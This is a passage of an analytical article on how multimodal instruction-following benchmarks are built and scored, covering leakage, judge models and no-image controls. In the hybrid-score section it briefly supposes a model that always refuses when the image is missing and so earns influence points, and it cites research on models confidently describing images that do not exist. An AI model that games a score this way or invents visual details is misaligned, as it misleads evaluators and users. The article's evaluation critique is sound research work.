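| Generation | 11,374 | – |
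| Automatic filters | 10,208 | 1,166 |
| Selection by integer programming | 2,545 | 7,663 |
| Human review | 2,258 | 287 |

In one sample, the question is whether an airplane is taking off or landing, and the known answer is "taking off". GPT-5.1 wrote a system message that requires the assistant to use aviation terms and explain each one in plain language. It also wrote a criterion for checking compliance and a reference response. The reference response follows the constraint and conveys the known answer by placing the plane just after "rotation", the moment when the nose lifts to leave the runway.

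To avoid repeating constraints, the pipeline varies two or three features within each sub-category. For instance, a length limit can apply to words, sentences or paragraphs, and can set a minimum, a maximum or an exact number.

GPT-5.1 then applied two filters. The first checks that the reference response preserves the correct answer, and the second checks that an evaluator could verify the constraint objectively. Calculated from the counts, the pass rate is 89.7%, although Yeo and Kim report 85.8%. The weakness of this step is that GPT-5.1 both wrote and filtered the candidates, so if it misunderstood a constraint when writing the reference response, it might well repeat the mistake when checking it.

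The remaining candidates received two scores from 1 to 5, one for how realistic the constraint is and one for how clearly a judge could decide whether a response satisfies it. With *p* for realism and *j* for clarity, the quality score is:

*Q* = 10 × min(*p*, *j*) + *p* + *j*

The formula heavily penalizes a low score on either measure. A candidate with scores of 5 and 2 gets 10 × 2 + 7 = 27, while one with two scores of 3 gets 10 × 3 + 6 = 36 and ranks higher despite its lower sum. Integer programming, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices, then selects the candidates with the highest total *Q*, with at most one per main category for each image. If that is the only limit, the method simply takes the best candidate in each category for each image. The 2,545 selected samples are close to the theoretical maximum of 517 × 5 = 2,585.

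GPT-5.1 ranked candidates in batches of five and converted the ranks to scores, so the best of five poor candidates could score 5 and the worst of five good ones could score 1. A high score means that a candidate ranked high in its batch, but not that it was free of errors.

The human reviewer saw only the 589 samples whose lower score was exactly 2, and rejected 287 of them, nearly half. The other 1,956 samples entered the benchmark without individual human review. Yeo and Kim describe all 2,258 final samples as human-verified, but the reviewer had approved only 302 of them, about 13%. The unreviewed samples had better scores and are probably better on average, but if one in twenty were faulty, the benchmark would contain about 98 faulty samples.

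Review removed 23.1% of the background-knowledge samples, 12.8% of the visual-processing samples and 3.1% of the format samples. Yeo and Kim attribute the high figure for background knowledge to the difficulty of turning a ban on outside knowledge into a rule that a judge can apply clearly. The percentages would also depend on how many samples from each category reached the reviewer, so they are not error rates for the categories.

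Despite these problems, starting from known answers has a major advantage because it lets VSysBench test whether a response is right about the image as well as whether it follows the constraint, which is much harder with VC-IFEngine's open-ended tasks. However, the constraint must leave the original answer intact, so the pipeline can make little use of instructions that change the correct answer.

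### Keeping only what a model can satisfy

The pipeline for *MM-IFEval-Pro* selects images and tasks in a similar way but tests each ordinary item before accepting it. A vision-language model answers the new prompt, a program runs all the rule checks on the answer, and the item stays only if every check passes. This removes items with contradictions that a reviewer could miss. For example, if a draft required exactly three sentences in total and at least two sentences in each of three paragraphs, no answer could pass and the pipeline would discard the item.

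The test covers only the constraints that have rule checks. One evaluation prompt, in Chinese, calls for one humorous line about a supermarket but also requires exactly four sentences of 5 to 20 characters each. InternVL3.5-8B, an open vision-language model, responded with a single sentence, which fits the request for one line but fails the check for four sentences. A four-sentence response would pass but ignore the request for one line. The conflict remains in the prompt because no program checks for "one line".

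The method can also keep items that make little sense as tasks. *MM-IFEval-Pro* lists a constraint that the whole response must be a palindrome. Describing a photograph usefully in a palindrome would be nearly impossible, but the palindrome "noon" could pass the rule whatever the photograph shows. A successful answer proves that the checked constraints are compatible with each other, but not that a response can satisfy them and also do the task.

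The filter also can't distinguish an impossible item from one that is merely too hard for the model that tests it. Suppose a pipeline drafts 50 easy items that the model passes 90% of the time, 50 hard items that it passes 10% of the time, and 10 contradictory items that no model could pass.

| | Drafted | Kept after one attempt | Kept if any of eight attempts passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (90%) | 50 | 45 | 50 |
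| Hard (10%) | 50 | 5 | 28 |
| Contradictory (0%) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Model's expected score on new answers | 45% | 82% | 61% |

The numbers of items kept are expected values. The model's true average on the 100 satisfiable items is 50%, but a filter that allows one attempt raises the measured average to 82% by removing most of the hard items. A filter that allows eight attempts removes the same contradictory items but distorts the score much less. Xu and colleagues used a filter of this kind for their text-only tasks.

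The distortion is greatest for the model that did the filtering, and probably also large for models with similar weaknesses. A model that fails on different constraints gains less, so the filter can change rankings as well as scores. The filter also makes the benchmark outdated sooner, because each item has already been passed by some existing model. Developers could reduce these effects by trying several strong models and having a person examine the items that none of them passes. Some of those items would be contradictory, but others would be difficult cases that the benchmark needs.

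VSysBench has a milder version of this bias. GPT-5.1 had to write a compliant reference response for every sample, but it had the known answer, so its ability to read the image mattered less. The filter therefore favors constraints that GPT-5.1 could satisfy more than images it could understand.

### Fitting constraints to the image

Zeng and colleagues designed VISA to prevent unsuitable items rather than discard them later. Before writing an instruction, VISA removes the constraint types that the image can't support. It can also propose new types, and it started with 76 handwritten types and added 234 over 126 rounds, including 105 about visual attributes and 70 about spatial relations. Each new type must have a checking method before it enters the library.

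Removing every constraint type that doesn't fit an image would also exclude some useful tests from a benchmark. A request to count the dogs in a photograph without dogs has a clear answer, zero, and tests whether the model invents something to satisfy the user. VISA's approach therefore works better for constraints that would have no meaning for the image than for those whose correct answer is "none".

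VISA also repairs items that fail its checks. It may edit the response, rewrite the instruction or simplify the constraints, and it stops if the result no longer improves. Of the 15,668 samples it kept, 65.3% passed without repair and the rest needed one to three attempts. Repair keeps samples that a simple filter would discard, but simplifying a constraint can make the item easier.

Zeng and colleagues tested VISA's samples on Qwen3.5-4B, the small model they planned to train, and classified 82.6% as easy, 15.9% as medium and 1.5% as hard. They attribute the high share of easy samples to the model's strong basic ability. Selecting only samples that passed verification probably contributes too, but measuring how much would require testing the rejected samples. Easy samples can still help stabilize a model's behavior in training, but a benchmark made up mostly of them would barely distinguish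 good models from each other.

### Prompts that describe the image

These checks for conflicts and satisfiability cannot detect whether a prompt gives away what the image shows, because such a prompt may still be consistent and easy to satisfy. For example, most of the constraints in the conference-room prompt from VC-IFEval's training set, discussed in the previous section, contain their own answers. The revised wordings below are suggestions.

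| Training prompt | What it gives away | Wording with less leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on the chairs, "symmetrically aligned on both sides" | their arrangement | Describe how the chairs are arranged |
| Note the contrast between the dark, soft carpet and polished furniture | the color and textures | Compare the floor with the furniture in color and texture |
| Compare the evenly distributed ceiling lights with daylight from the large windows | both light sources and their appearance | Identify the light sources and compare their effects |
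| Count the chairs and mention their consistent design | that the chairs match | Count the chairs and say whether they match |
| Predict how closing the blinds would make the room more intimate and focused | the prediction | Predict how closing the blinds would change the room |

The revisions keep the subject of each constraint but remove the answer. They can't remove every clue, because a request to count chairs implies that there are probably chairs. Rewording also can't fix a constraint that depends only weakly on the image. The last constraint is still easy to satisfy without the image, since closing the blinds makes almost any room darker.

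The wording of a test item can change its blind pass rate, which is how often a response written without seeing the image is correct. In a hypothetical set of 100 conference room photographs, the chairs line both sides of a table in 60, form a horseshoe in 25, and have some other arrangement in 15. The original wording suits only the first 60, and a response that repeats "symmetrically aligned on both sides" is correct for all of them, so its blind pass rate is 100%. The revised wording suits all 100, and the same response is correct for 60, so the rate falls to 60%. A model can still guess well from what conference rooms usually look like, but it can no longer copy the answer from the prompt.

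Leakage also makes errors in the prompt more harmful. If the pipeline misreads a photograph and describes chairs on both sides when they are only on one, a model cannot both follow the prompt and describe the chairs correctly. Neutral wording avoids this conflict because it doesn't specify where the chairs are.

To prevent leakage, VISA prompts the constraint selector to refer to objects by role or category without revealing the answer, and prompts the model that writes the final instruction not to disclose evidence that should come from the image. VC-IFEngine's published prompts contain no such rule. VISA relies on the models to follow these prompts, which they may not always do. It checks that the final instruction mentions every selected constraint, and a similar check could look for answers that the instruction gives away.

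*Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* prints none of VC-IFEval's 300 benchmark items, so it is unclear whether they leak answers as much as the training examples do. One example suggests that the benchmark's developers can avoid the problem. In the training prompt about the ski resort, the crowd near the lifts "appears higher due to the concentration of activity", in contrast to more dispersed groups on the slopes. In the version used to compare two human annotators, the constraint is only to compare the density of people near the ski lifts. The shorter wording removes the answer, but it also omits what to compare the lifts with. "Compare the density of people near the lifts and on the slopes" would solve both problems.

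One item in the MM-IFEval benchmark includes a constraint that reveals what the image shows. The item asks what might have led to a dog's behavior, and the constraint is to bold the first use of "aggressive behavior" in each paragraph. A model can therefore write about an aggressive dog without seeing the photograph. The constraint could instead require bolding the first phrase in each paragraph that names the dog's behavior. That would hide the answer, but a checker could no longer search for a fixed phrase and would need the image to judge whether the named behavior was correct.

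A geometry item in MM-IFEval describes almost the whole figure in its text. It gives the area of triangle ABC as 28 square centimeters and states that D, E and F are the midpoints of BC, AD and CE. The model has to find the area of a shaded region. It can work out from the text alone that triangle BEC has half the area of ABC, or 14 square centimeters, and that a line from B to F divides BEC into two triangles of 7 each. If either of these is the shaded region, the answer is 7, and the model doesn't need to identify which one is shaded.

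The supermarket prompt in MM-IFEval-Pro has the same weakness. It describes the scene as busy and mentions the shopping rush, so a model could easily write four jokes about long queues without the image. These examples show that the text of a benchmark item can reveal what the image shows, but a handful of printed items is too few to estimate how often this happens.

VSysBench's system messages give smaller clues. The question about fruit next to the plums has one for a grocery assistant, and the question about the airplane has one for a pilots' assistant. These roles reveal the general subject, but so do the questions. The aviation message also lists example terms for the assistant to explain, including "rotation" and "climb-out" for takeoff and "flare" and "rollout" for landing. Because the list covers both, the model still has to look at the airplane to choose the right terms.

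## How a response is checked against a visual constraint

Ding and colleagues assign one or two checking methods to each of MM-IFEval's 32 constraint types. They check responses to the perception-level questions against stored answers.

| Method | Applies to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule check | 7 types | write 50 to 80 words |
| Rule check and direct judging | 3 types | mention "GreenTech" exactly three times |
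| Direct judging | 16 types | use only the past tense |
| Comparative judging | 6 types | write in a sad tone |
| Stored answer | 100 perception-level questions | list the letters visible on a half-covered poster |

Half of the types depend on direct judging alone, although a program could check some of them. For example, a parser can check whether a response is well-formed XML, but MM-IFEval leaves this to the judge model.

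### Rule checks

For each constraint that a program will check, a language model chooses from 18 prewritten functions and extracts the parameters from the constraint's wording. For example, "The number of words should be between 50 and 80" becomes a word-count check with limits of 50 and 80. People reviewed these choices. A wrong limit could produce wrong verdicts for every model tested.

Even with the right parameters, a simple function can judge a response wrongly. Suppose the image shows a fruit stall and the constraint bans the word "apple". One of MM-IFEval's functions looks for a forbidden substring. A literal search would find "apple" inside "pineapple" and fail a response that obeyed the rule. The same function would pass a description of a shoe shop, because it checks only for the banned word.

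### Direct judging

In direct judging, a judge model reads a constraint and a response and decides whether the response complies. One constraint from Ding and colleagues bans mentioning any color. For a photograph of a blue bus on a wet street, "A bus waits on a wet street" passes and "A blue bus waits on a wet street" fails. "A tram climbs a snowy hill" also passes, although it describes something that isn't in the photograph.

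MM-IFEval's judge appears unable to detect when a response contradicts the image. Ding and colleagues write that it receives "the constraint and answer of the model under test", and they don't mention the image. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* raises the same problem, arguing that the judge may accept such responses.

To catch the false description, the judge needs both the image and a constraint about what the image shows. The tram response does avoid colors, so even a judge that could see the bus should pass it on that constraint. VC-IFEval gives its judge, GPT-4o, the image, the task, the response and each visual constraint.

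The judge, GPT-4o, then has to perceive the image correctly itself. Suppose the constraint is to count the vehicles on the main street and the response correctly gives eight. If the judge overlooks a car half hidden behind a bus, it counts seven and rejects the response. It would also accept a response that wrongly gave seven.

### Comparative judging

Tone, style and role are hard to judge from a single response, because there is no clear point at which a text becomes sad. For these constraints, the tested model answers twice, once with the full prompt and once with the constraint under test removed, and the judge compares the two responses for evidence that the model acted on the constraint. If the prompt asks for a sad description of a photograph of an empty playground, the response without the constraint might list the swings and the slide, while the response with it might dwell on the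 children who no longer come.

The method has trouble when the response written without the constraint already satisfies it. A model might describe a funeral just as sadly without the instruction as with it. Ding and colleagues say in their appendix that the judge looks for significant differences between the responses, so the model would fail despite writing what the user wanted. In their main text, the judge instead decides whether the constrained response follows the requirement more closely. The two funeral descriptions would still tie, and a cheerful description could pass just by being less cheerful than the other.

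Comparing two responses also doesn't stop a model from inventing details. The model could make the playground seem sadder by adding a crying child who isn't in the photograph, and a judge that reads only the two responses might well reward the addition. VC-IFEval also compares pairs of responses, but it removes the image instead of the constraint, as the next section explains.

### Stored answers

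In one perception-level question, the model must imagine covering the right half of a poster and list the letters that remain visible, in order and separated by commas. The checker compares the response with the stored answer, "R, e, a, d, i, n, a, f, u".

A single score can confuse errors in reading the image with errors in formatting the answer. Suppose a model is asked to list the letters on a poster, separated by commas, and writes "R e a d i n a f u". It has read the letters correctly but left out the commas. An exact match would score this answer zero, the same as one with the wrong letters. A match that ignores punctuation would miss the formatting error.

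Longer responses are harder to check by text matching because they may express the correct answer in other words. For example, a text search for "taking off" would reject the reference response in VSysBench's airplane sample because it gives the answer in technical terms. Yeo and Kim therefore have GPT-5-Mini score each response from 0 to 1 for correctness and separately for compliance with the constraint.

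### Rule checks that reach the image

*MM-IFEval-Pro* replaces judge models with programs for all 52 of its constraint subcategories. This removes judge error and makes scores repeatable, but the programs still need suitable conventions. For example, a word counter that splits text at spaces would treat most Chinese sentences as one word. For Chinese responses, the benchmark instead counts characters and treats each run of digits as one unit, so the date 2026年5月10日 has a length of six.

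Most of these constraints concern properties of the text, such as length, keywords, number formats, headings and letter case. Four short sentences about a beach would therefore pass the check for the supermarket prompt from the previous section.

A program can check a claim about the image only if it has a stored fact to compare with the response. *MM-IFEval-Pro* describes three such checks, based on the text in an image, the position of an object and a value in a chart.

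A transcription can contain serious mistakes and still meet the limit of 0.1 on normalized edit distance. One printed example contains about 75 Chinese characters, including the dispatch and delivery dates of a parcel. Seven wrong characters would give a distance of about 0.09, so a response could get both dates wrong and still pass. An otherwise perfect copy that began with an 11-character Chinese phrase such as "The text in the image is as follows" would have a distance of about 0.13 and fail, unless the program removed the phrase first.

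For positions, the model gives the coordinates of a box around an object, and the program compares it with a box from an existing annotated dataset. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both boxes share divided by the total area that they cover:

IoU = shared area / (area of box A + area of box B − shared area)

Suppose the annotated box around a car runs from 100 to 300 horizontally and from 100 to 200 vertically, and the model's box runs from 120 to 320 and from 110 to 210. Each box has an area of 20,000, and they share 180 × 90 = 16,200. The IoU is 16,200 / 23,800, or about 0.68, which would pass a threshold of 0.5. But if the model gave the same box on a scale from 0 to 1,000 while the annotation used pixels, the program could find little or no overlap and fail the response even though the model had located the car correctly. *MM-IFEval-Pro* reduces this risk by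 specifying an output format in the prompt and checking it separately, although a format such as [x1, y1, x2, y2] doesn't specify the scale.

For charts, the program extracts a number from the response and compares it with the true value at the requested precision. If the true value is 37.46 and the prompt asks for one decimal place after the word "Answer:", "Answer: 37.5" passes. "The value is 37.5" is equally accurate but lacks "Answer:". The format check and the value check use the same search pattern to find the number, so this response would probably fail both, and a formatting mistake would look like a misread chart.

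*MM-IFEval-Pro* presents the box and chart checks as additions to its training data, but explicitly uses transcription for test items too. Some test items may also use the box overlap check, since the paper lists it as a constraint type and describes the test set as covering all 52 subcategories. These methods show what rule checks can do with images, but they aren't evidence that the benchmark's score mainly measures visual accuracy.

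The programs work because the response contains something with a fixed form, such as a box, a number or copied text. An open-ended description is much harder to check this way. To check "mention only objects on the left", a program could store the position of every object in the photograph, but it would still have to recognize that "the cyclist" and "a man on a bike" are the same object, and that "traffic" includes the taxi on the right. A judge model can handle such wording, but it may misread the image or apply the constraint too loosely. A benchmark could combine the two methods by having people record the facts and a judge model compare the response with that record. The judge would not need to count the cars itself, although any mistake in the record would affect the results of every model tested.

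### How often VC-IFEval's judge agrees with people

*Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* says rule-based checks are infeasible for most of VC-IFEval's constraints, so the benchmark depends heavily on its judge. A validation study on 400 randomly selected instances found the following agreement rates.

| Verdicts compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Automatic judge and people, on whether constraints were violated | 90% |
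| Automatic judge and people, on responses with and without the image | 92% |
| GPT-based judge and Qwen2.5-VL, on direct verdicts | 86% |

The rates are high, but the 400 instances came from VC-IFDPO, the preference-training set that accompanies the benchmark, not from VC-IFEval itself. Each instance pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. For 80% of the pairs, the developers produced the rejected response by removing half of the visual constraints from the prompt, and for the rest they altered the image.

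When a model never receives a constraint, many of its violations are probably easy to spot. If it isn't told to count the chairs, for example, it will often give no number at all. On the benchmark, a model receives every constraint and is more likely to fail by miscounting, such as reporting 15 chairs when there are 16. A judge could detect nearly all the missing counts and still overlook many of the wrong ones.

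The study of direct verdicts also had people check the judge only on constraints it had marked as violated. This gives some indication of how often the judge wrongly fails a response, but not of how often it wrongly passes one. Wrong passes are a particular concern because judge models tend to be lenient on text-only constraints.

Agreement between two judge models is weaker evidence still, since both may make the same mistake. They may also agree by chance. If each judge passed 70% of constraints and their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An agreement rate of 86% would then correspond to a Cohen's kappa of 0.28 / 0.42, or about 0.67. The second judge, Qwen2.5-VL, may also be biased, because it belongs to the same family as Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which wrote the preferred responses in the training set.

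### Counts, positions and attributes

The validation study doesn't report agreement separately for counts, positions and attributes. The judge model's own accuracy on questions about images gives a rough indication of how well it can check these. Ding and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o answered only 44% of MM-IFEval's perception-level questions correctly. These questions are deliberately difficult, and some also test formatting, so GPT-4o's error rate as a judge is not necessarily 56%.

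Checking an answer can be easier than producing one. To verify that a bus is red, the judge only has to find the bus and look at its color. To verify that a bicycle is to the left of the bus, it has to find both objects and compare their positions. Knowing the proposed answer helps least with counts, because the judge still has to find every object and avoid counting any of them twice. The judge's error rate could therefore be much higher for counts than for attributes such as color, and an overall agreement rate of 90% would not show the difference.

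Newer models should make better judges, but they still make mistakes on images. In 2026, Yeo and Kim measured models' accuracy on the MM-Vet v2 questions, which test skills such as recognition, reading text and spatial awareness. With the default system prompt, GPT-4o scored 76.6% and Claude Opus 4.7, the best model tested, scored 83.1%.

### What happens when the judge changes

Yeo and Kim also tested how much VSysBench's results depend on the judge. They had GPT-5-Mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score responses from the same nine models. The table shows results for five of these models on prompts where the user's request is compatible with the system message. Each cell gives the judges' scores in the order listed above.

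| Model tested | Constraint compliance (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19.1 / 14.5 / 13.5 | 10.6 / 14.0 / 17.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.1 / 53.1 / 50.9 | 40.3 / 56.2 / 61.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.5 / 80.5 / 82.4 | 48.4 / 68.0 / 72.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1 / 80.7 / 74.7 | 50.8 / 68.8 / 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.4 / 85.3 / 84.0 | 52.4 / 70.8 / 75.9 |

Across all nine models, switching the judge from GPT-5-Mini to Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the compliance score by 4.9 points on average and task accuracy by 19.2 points. The change in accuracy is surprising because both judges had the correct answer to every question. They may have given different amounts of credit to responses that expressed the answer indirectly, as in the airplane sample, or that included other mistakes.

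All three judges rank the models identically by task accuracy on these prompts, which supports Yeo and Kim's conclusion that the choice of judge doesn't alter their main findings. For compliance, however, GPT-5-Mini ranks GPT-5.4 first, while the other two judges rank Claude Opus 4.7 first. Simple favoritism towards a judge's own model family doesn't explain this difference, because GPT-4o gives both Claude models higher compliance scores than Claude Sonnet 4.6 does.

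The size of some effects also depends on the judge. With GPT-5-Mini as judge, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy falls from 83.1% with the default prompt to 52.4% with VSysBench's system messages. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, its accuracy with the system messages is 75.9%. The comparison doesn't include Sonnet's score for the default prompt, which a more lenient judge might also raise, but the size of the 31-point drop clearly depends on the judge.

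These comparisons use average scores, so they don't show how often the judges agree on individual responses. Two judges could each pass 80 of 100 responses but disagree on 40, if the 20 that one failed were all passed by the other. The results also aren't separated by constraint category. Since only about a third of VSysBench's constraints depend on the image, the similar compliance scores may mostly reflect agreement on constraints that don't.

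Published MM-IFEval scores may also come from different judges. Ding and colleagues recommend running the benchmark with a toolkit whose default judge is a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, but their instructions include an example that switches to GPT-4.1. They report an MM-IFEval score of 39.7 for LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, while *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* reports 50.2 for the same model. The two papers' scores for this model on IFEval, which uses only rule checks, differ by 1.1 points (50.7 and 51.8).

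A different judge may explain the gap on MM-IFEval. The higher score might instead leave out the perception-level questions, but even the compose-level score from Ding and colleagues was only 45.9. Comparing models across publications requires knowing which judge was used and which questions the score includes.

### How judge errors shift a score

A judge can pass a response that breaks a constraint or fail a response that satisfies it. If *p* is the true share of satisfied constraints, *a* is the share of violations that the judge passes, and *b* is the share of satisfied constraints that it fails, the measured score *m* is:

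*m* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

The table applies this to two hypothetical judges. The lenient one passes 20% of violations and fails 5% of satisfied constraints, and the strict one passes 5% of violations and fails 20% of satisfied constraints.

| True score | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 35% |
| 60% | 65% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 65% |
| 100% | 95% | 80% |

A model with a true score of 60% gets 65% from the lenient judge and 50% from the other. Both judges also make models look more alike, because a true difference of 20 points becomes 15. The lenient judge gives the correct score at 80%, where its two kinds of error cancel out. A judge that matches the human score for one model may therefore be inaccurate for a weaker or stronger one.

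Because the rate of false passes is unknown for VC-IFEval, the true score could fall anywhere in a wide range. Suppose the judge gives 1,000 verdicts, 700 passes and 300 failures, and 90% of the failures are correct. The other 30 failures should have been passes. If 5% of the passes are wrong, the true score is (700 − 35 + 30) / 1,000, or 69.5%, almost the same as the measured 70%. If 20% of the passes are wrong, the true score is 59%.

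The formula gives the same correction for every model only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. This may not hold for visual constraints, because a judge and a tested model can misperceive the same images. On 100 counting questions, for example, a judge might miscount 20 images and accept only responses that match its own count. A model that counts every image correctly would then score 80%, while a model that gives the same 20 wrong counts as the judge would score 100% with only 80 correct answers.

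Developers could detect such problems by having people check a random sample of passes and failures covering each constraint type and several tested models. If they checked 200 passes for one type, they could estimate a 10% rate of wrong passes to within about four percentage points. For counts, they could more simply record the correct number for each image once and compare every response with it.

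## Testing whether the image changed the answer

A model could guess correctly without using the image, and even a perfect judge could pass its answer. The usual check is a no-image run, in which the same model receives the same prompt without the image. If it does just as well, the original score is not evidence that the model used the image.

### The comparison in VC-IFEval

To compute its score, VC-IFEval has the tested model answer every item twice, once with the image and once without. A judge model checks the with-image response against each constraint, as described in the previous section, and a judge given a separate prompt compares the two responses.

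*Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* describes this comparison in three ways. In the account of the method, the judge decides whether the image "leads to better constraint satisfaction". In the definition of the score, the judge decides whether it prefers the response generated with the image. In the printed prompt, the judge must instead reply "Influenced" or "Not influenced", depending on whether the image had a "substantive influence" on the answer.

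The judge receives the question and both responses, with labels that show which one had the image, but it doesn't receive the image. It should reply "Influenced" if the with-image response contains details that "plausibly come from visual evidence", such as colors or counts, and the other response lacks them or gets them wrong. A difference in conclusions also counts if visual cues caused it. If the responses differ only in minor wording, the judge should reply "Not influenced".

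An image can influence a response without improving compliance. Suppose the prompt asks for the number of vehicles on a busy street. With the photograph, the model writes, "Eight vehicles fill the street, led by a blue bus." Without it, the model writes, "Several cars and taxis crowd the street." The judge will probably reply "Influenced", because an exact number and a blue bus look like details from a photograph. If the street has seven vehicles and the bus is red, the with-image response still fails the counting constraint, so the image has not improved compliance. The judge can't detect this because it doesn't see the image. It also can't detect wrong details in the no-image response, although its prompt instructs it to take such errors into account.

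### The hybrid score

VC-IFEval averages the two judgments. For *N* items, a model's score is:

*S* = (1 / 2*N*) × Σ (CFA*ᵢ* + IIS*ᵢ*)

The constraint-following accuracy, CFA*ᵢ*, measures whether the with-image response to item *i* satisfies the constraints. The image influence score, IIS*ᵢ*, is 1 if the comparison favors the image and 0 otherwise. Each score contributes half of the total.

The definition of CFA is ambiguous. The paper says that the judge's verdicts combine into a binary score for each item, which presumably means 1 if the response satisfies every constraint and 0 otherwise. But the same paragraph defines overall CFA as the proportion of satisfied constraints across the dataset. A model that satisfies five of the six constraints on every item and always receives the influence point would have a CFA of 0% under the first definition and 83% under the second, so its hybrid score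 would be either 50% or 92%.

Even when CFA is clearly defined, adding the two parts can rank models in a surprising order. This invented example uses the binary definition and four items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: constraints satisfied | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Model A: image influence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B: constraints satisfied | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
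| Model B: image influence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Model A scores (3 + 1) / 8 = 0.50 and model B scores (1 + 4) / 8 = 0.625. Model B ranks higher although it followed the instructions on only one item, while model A followed them on three. Some of model A's successes may have been good guesses, which the influence score is meant to detect. But model B gets half credit for three responses that broke the constraints, only because they would have been different without the image.

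The average also doesn't show whether the two points came from the same items. A model scores 0.50 if it follows the constraints and uses the image on the same half of the items, and does neither on the other half. It also scores 0.50 if it follows the constraints on one half with no sign that the image influenced its answers, and fails them on the other half despite clear signs that it did. Publishing both judgments for every item would let readers tell these cases apart.

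Good guessing can lower the score too. Suppose two models give identical responses to a photograph, correctly counting two blue chairs. Without the image, one guesses "two" and the other guesses "five". If the judge compares only the counts given with and without the image, the first model loses its influence point because it guessed correctly, so it scores 0.5 on the item and the other scores 1.

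### Refusals and invented images

The comparison is fair only if the no-image response is a real attempt at the task. A model might instead write, "I don't see an image. Could you upload it?" This is the most helpful reply for a user, but it doesn't work as a control because it lacks every visual detail in the with-image response, so the judge's instructions lead to "Influenced". A model that always replied this way when the image was missing could earn every influence point and score 0.5 without satisfying the constraints on any item.

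Models differ in how often they notice that an image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images that did not exist, such as a request for the number on a license plate, and sent them to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Otherwise, they pointed out that there was no image or expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added an instruction, common in evaluations, to base statements on the visual evidence, most models described a nonexistent image 90–100% of the time.

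The number of refusals in a no-image run therefore depends on the prompt's wording as well as the model. VC-IFEval's constraints often mention "the image" or a part of it, which may discourage refusals in the same way. To keep refusals from inflating the influence score, developers could count them separately and compare responses only where the model attempted the task.

Another problem is that invented descriptions change from one attempt to the next. When asked what language a nonexistent newspaper was in, Gemini 3 Pro answered Spanish at one reasoning setting and Chinese at another, both times citing text it had supposedly read. In another test, Asadi and colleagues asked the same model 200 times to diagnose a missing medical image and got a range of diagnoses. Two responses can therefore differ in their details even when the model had no image for either.

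Two responses to the same prompt can differ even when the image has no effect, so a difference between them means little without a baseline. VC-IFEval could measure this baseline by giving the judge two responses generated without the image and labeling one as the response with the image. If the judge replied "Influenced" for 30% of these pairs, a rate of 70% on the real pairs would be much weaker evidence that the image changed the answers. The same check would show whether the labels lead the judge to expect an effect. The 92% agreement between the judge and human annotators can't replace this baseline, because one response in each pair they judged was generated with the image.

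### No-image runs on questions with known answers

The comparison is simpler for visual questions with a single correct answer, because researchers can measure accuracy with and without the image and don't need a judge to decide whether the image influenced the answer. Several studies did this in 2026 and got very different results.

In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had five models from different companies answer 23,250 questions from 18 popular benchmarks, eight times each, from the text alone. The models were right 66.7% of the time on AI2D, which has questions about school science diagrams, and 51.2% of the time on MMMU, which has college-level questions from many subjects. The researchers give two reasons why models can answer correctly without the image: the wording or the options may leave only one plausible answer, or the answer may be a fact the model already knows.

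*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (Joshi, Yin et al., 2026) gives some typical examples. One AI2D question asks how many stages there are in a mosquito's development, and a model can answer "4" without the diagram. Another question asks for the color of a toilet, and "white" is a safe guess. A third asks how often the digit 2 appears in the numbers from 1 to 30, which needs no image.

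Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *HumanVQA* that models were much less able to guess the answers without the image. They took 960 questions from ten benchmarks, reduced each to two options and tested 20 models. Accuracy was 57–94% with the image and 49–60% without it. Random choice would give 50%, so most models did little better than chance without the image. GPT-4.1 had the highest accuracy without images, 59.6%, and reached 87.0% with them. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate model with images, fell from 93.5% to 55.2% without them.

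*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports even lower blind accuracy. Six open models answered questions without the images, and a judge model compared each answer with a reference. On questions from existing benchmarks, accuracy fell from 40–69% with the images to 5–9% without them.

| Questions | Models | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D, tested by Yuan and colleagues | average of five | 66.7% | – |
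| MMMU, tested by Yuan and colleagues | average of five | 51.2% | – |
| MMMU-Pro, tested by Asadi and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% |
| MicroVQA, tested by Asadi and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% |
| Ten benchmarks with two options, tested by Kang and colleagues | range of 20 | 49–60% | 57–94% |
| Benchmark questions, tested by Singla and colleagues | range of six | 5–9% | 40–69% |

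These percentages are not directly comparable, because the chance of answering correctly by luck varies. MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, has five options per question, so GPT-5.1's 43.8% is more than twice the 20% expected from random choice. That score is stronger evidence of guessing from text than 55% on questions with two options, where random choice would give 50%. An answer written from scratch rarely matches a reference by luck, which probably keeps the figures from Singla and colleagues low. Refusals, which earn no credit, may lower them further.

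Answer options also inflate accuracy when the image is present. Joshi and colleagues removed the options from AI2D and had 27 models write their own answers. The models' average accuracy with the image fell from 77.6% to 40.5%.

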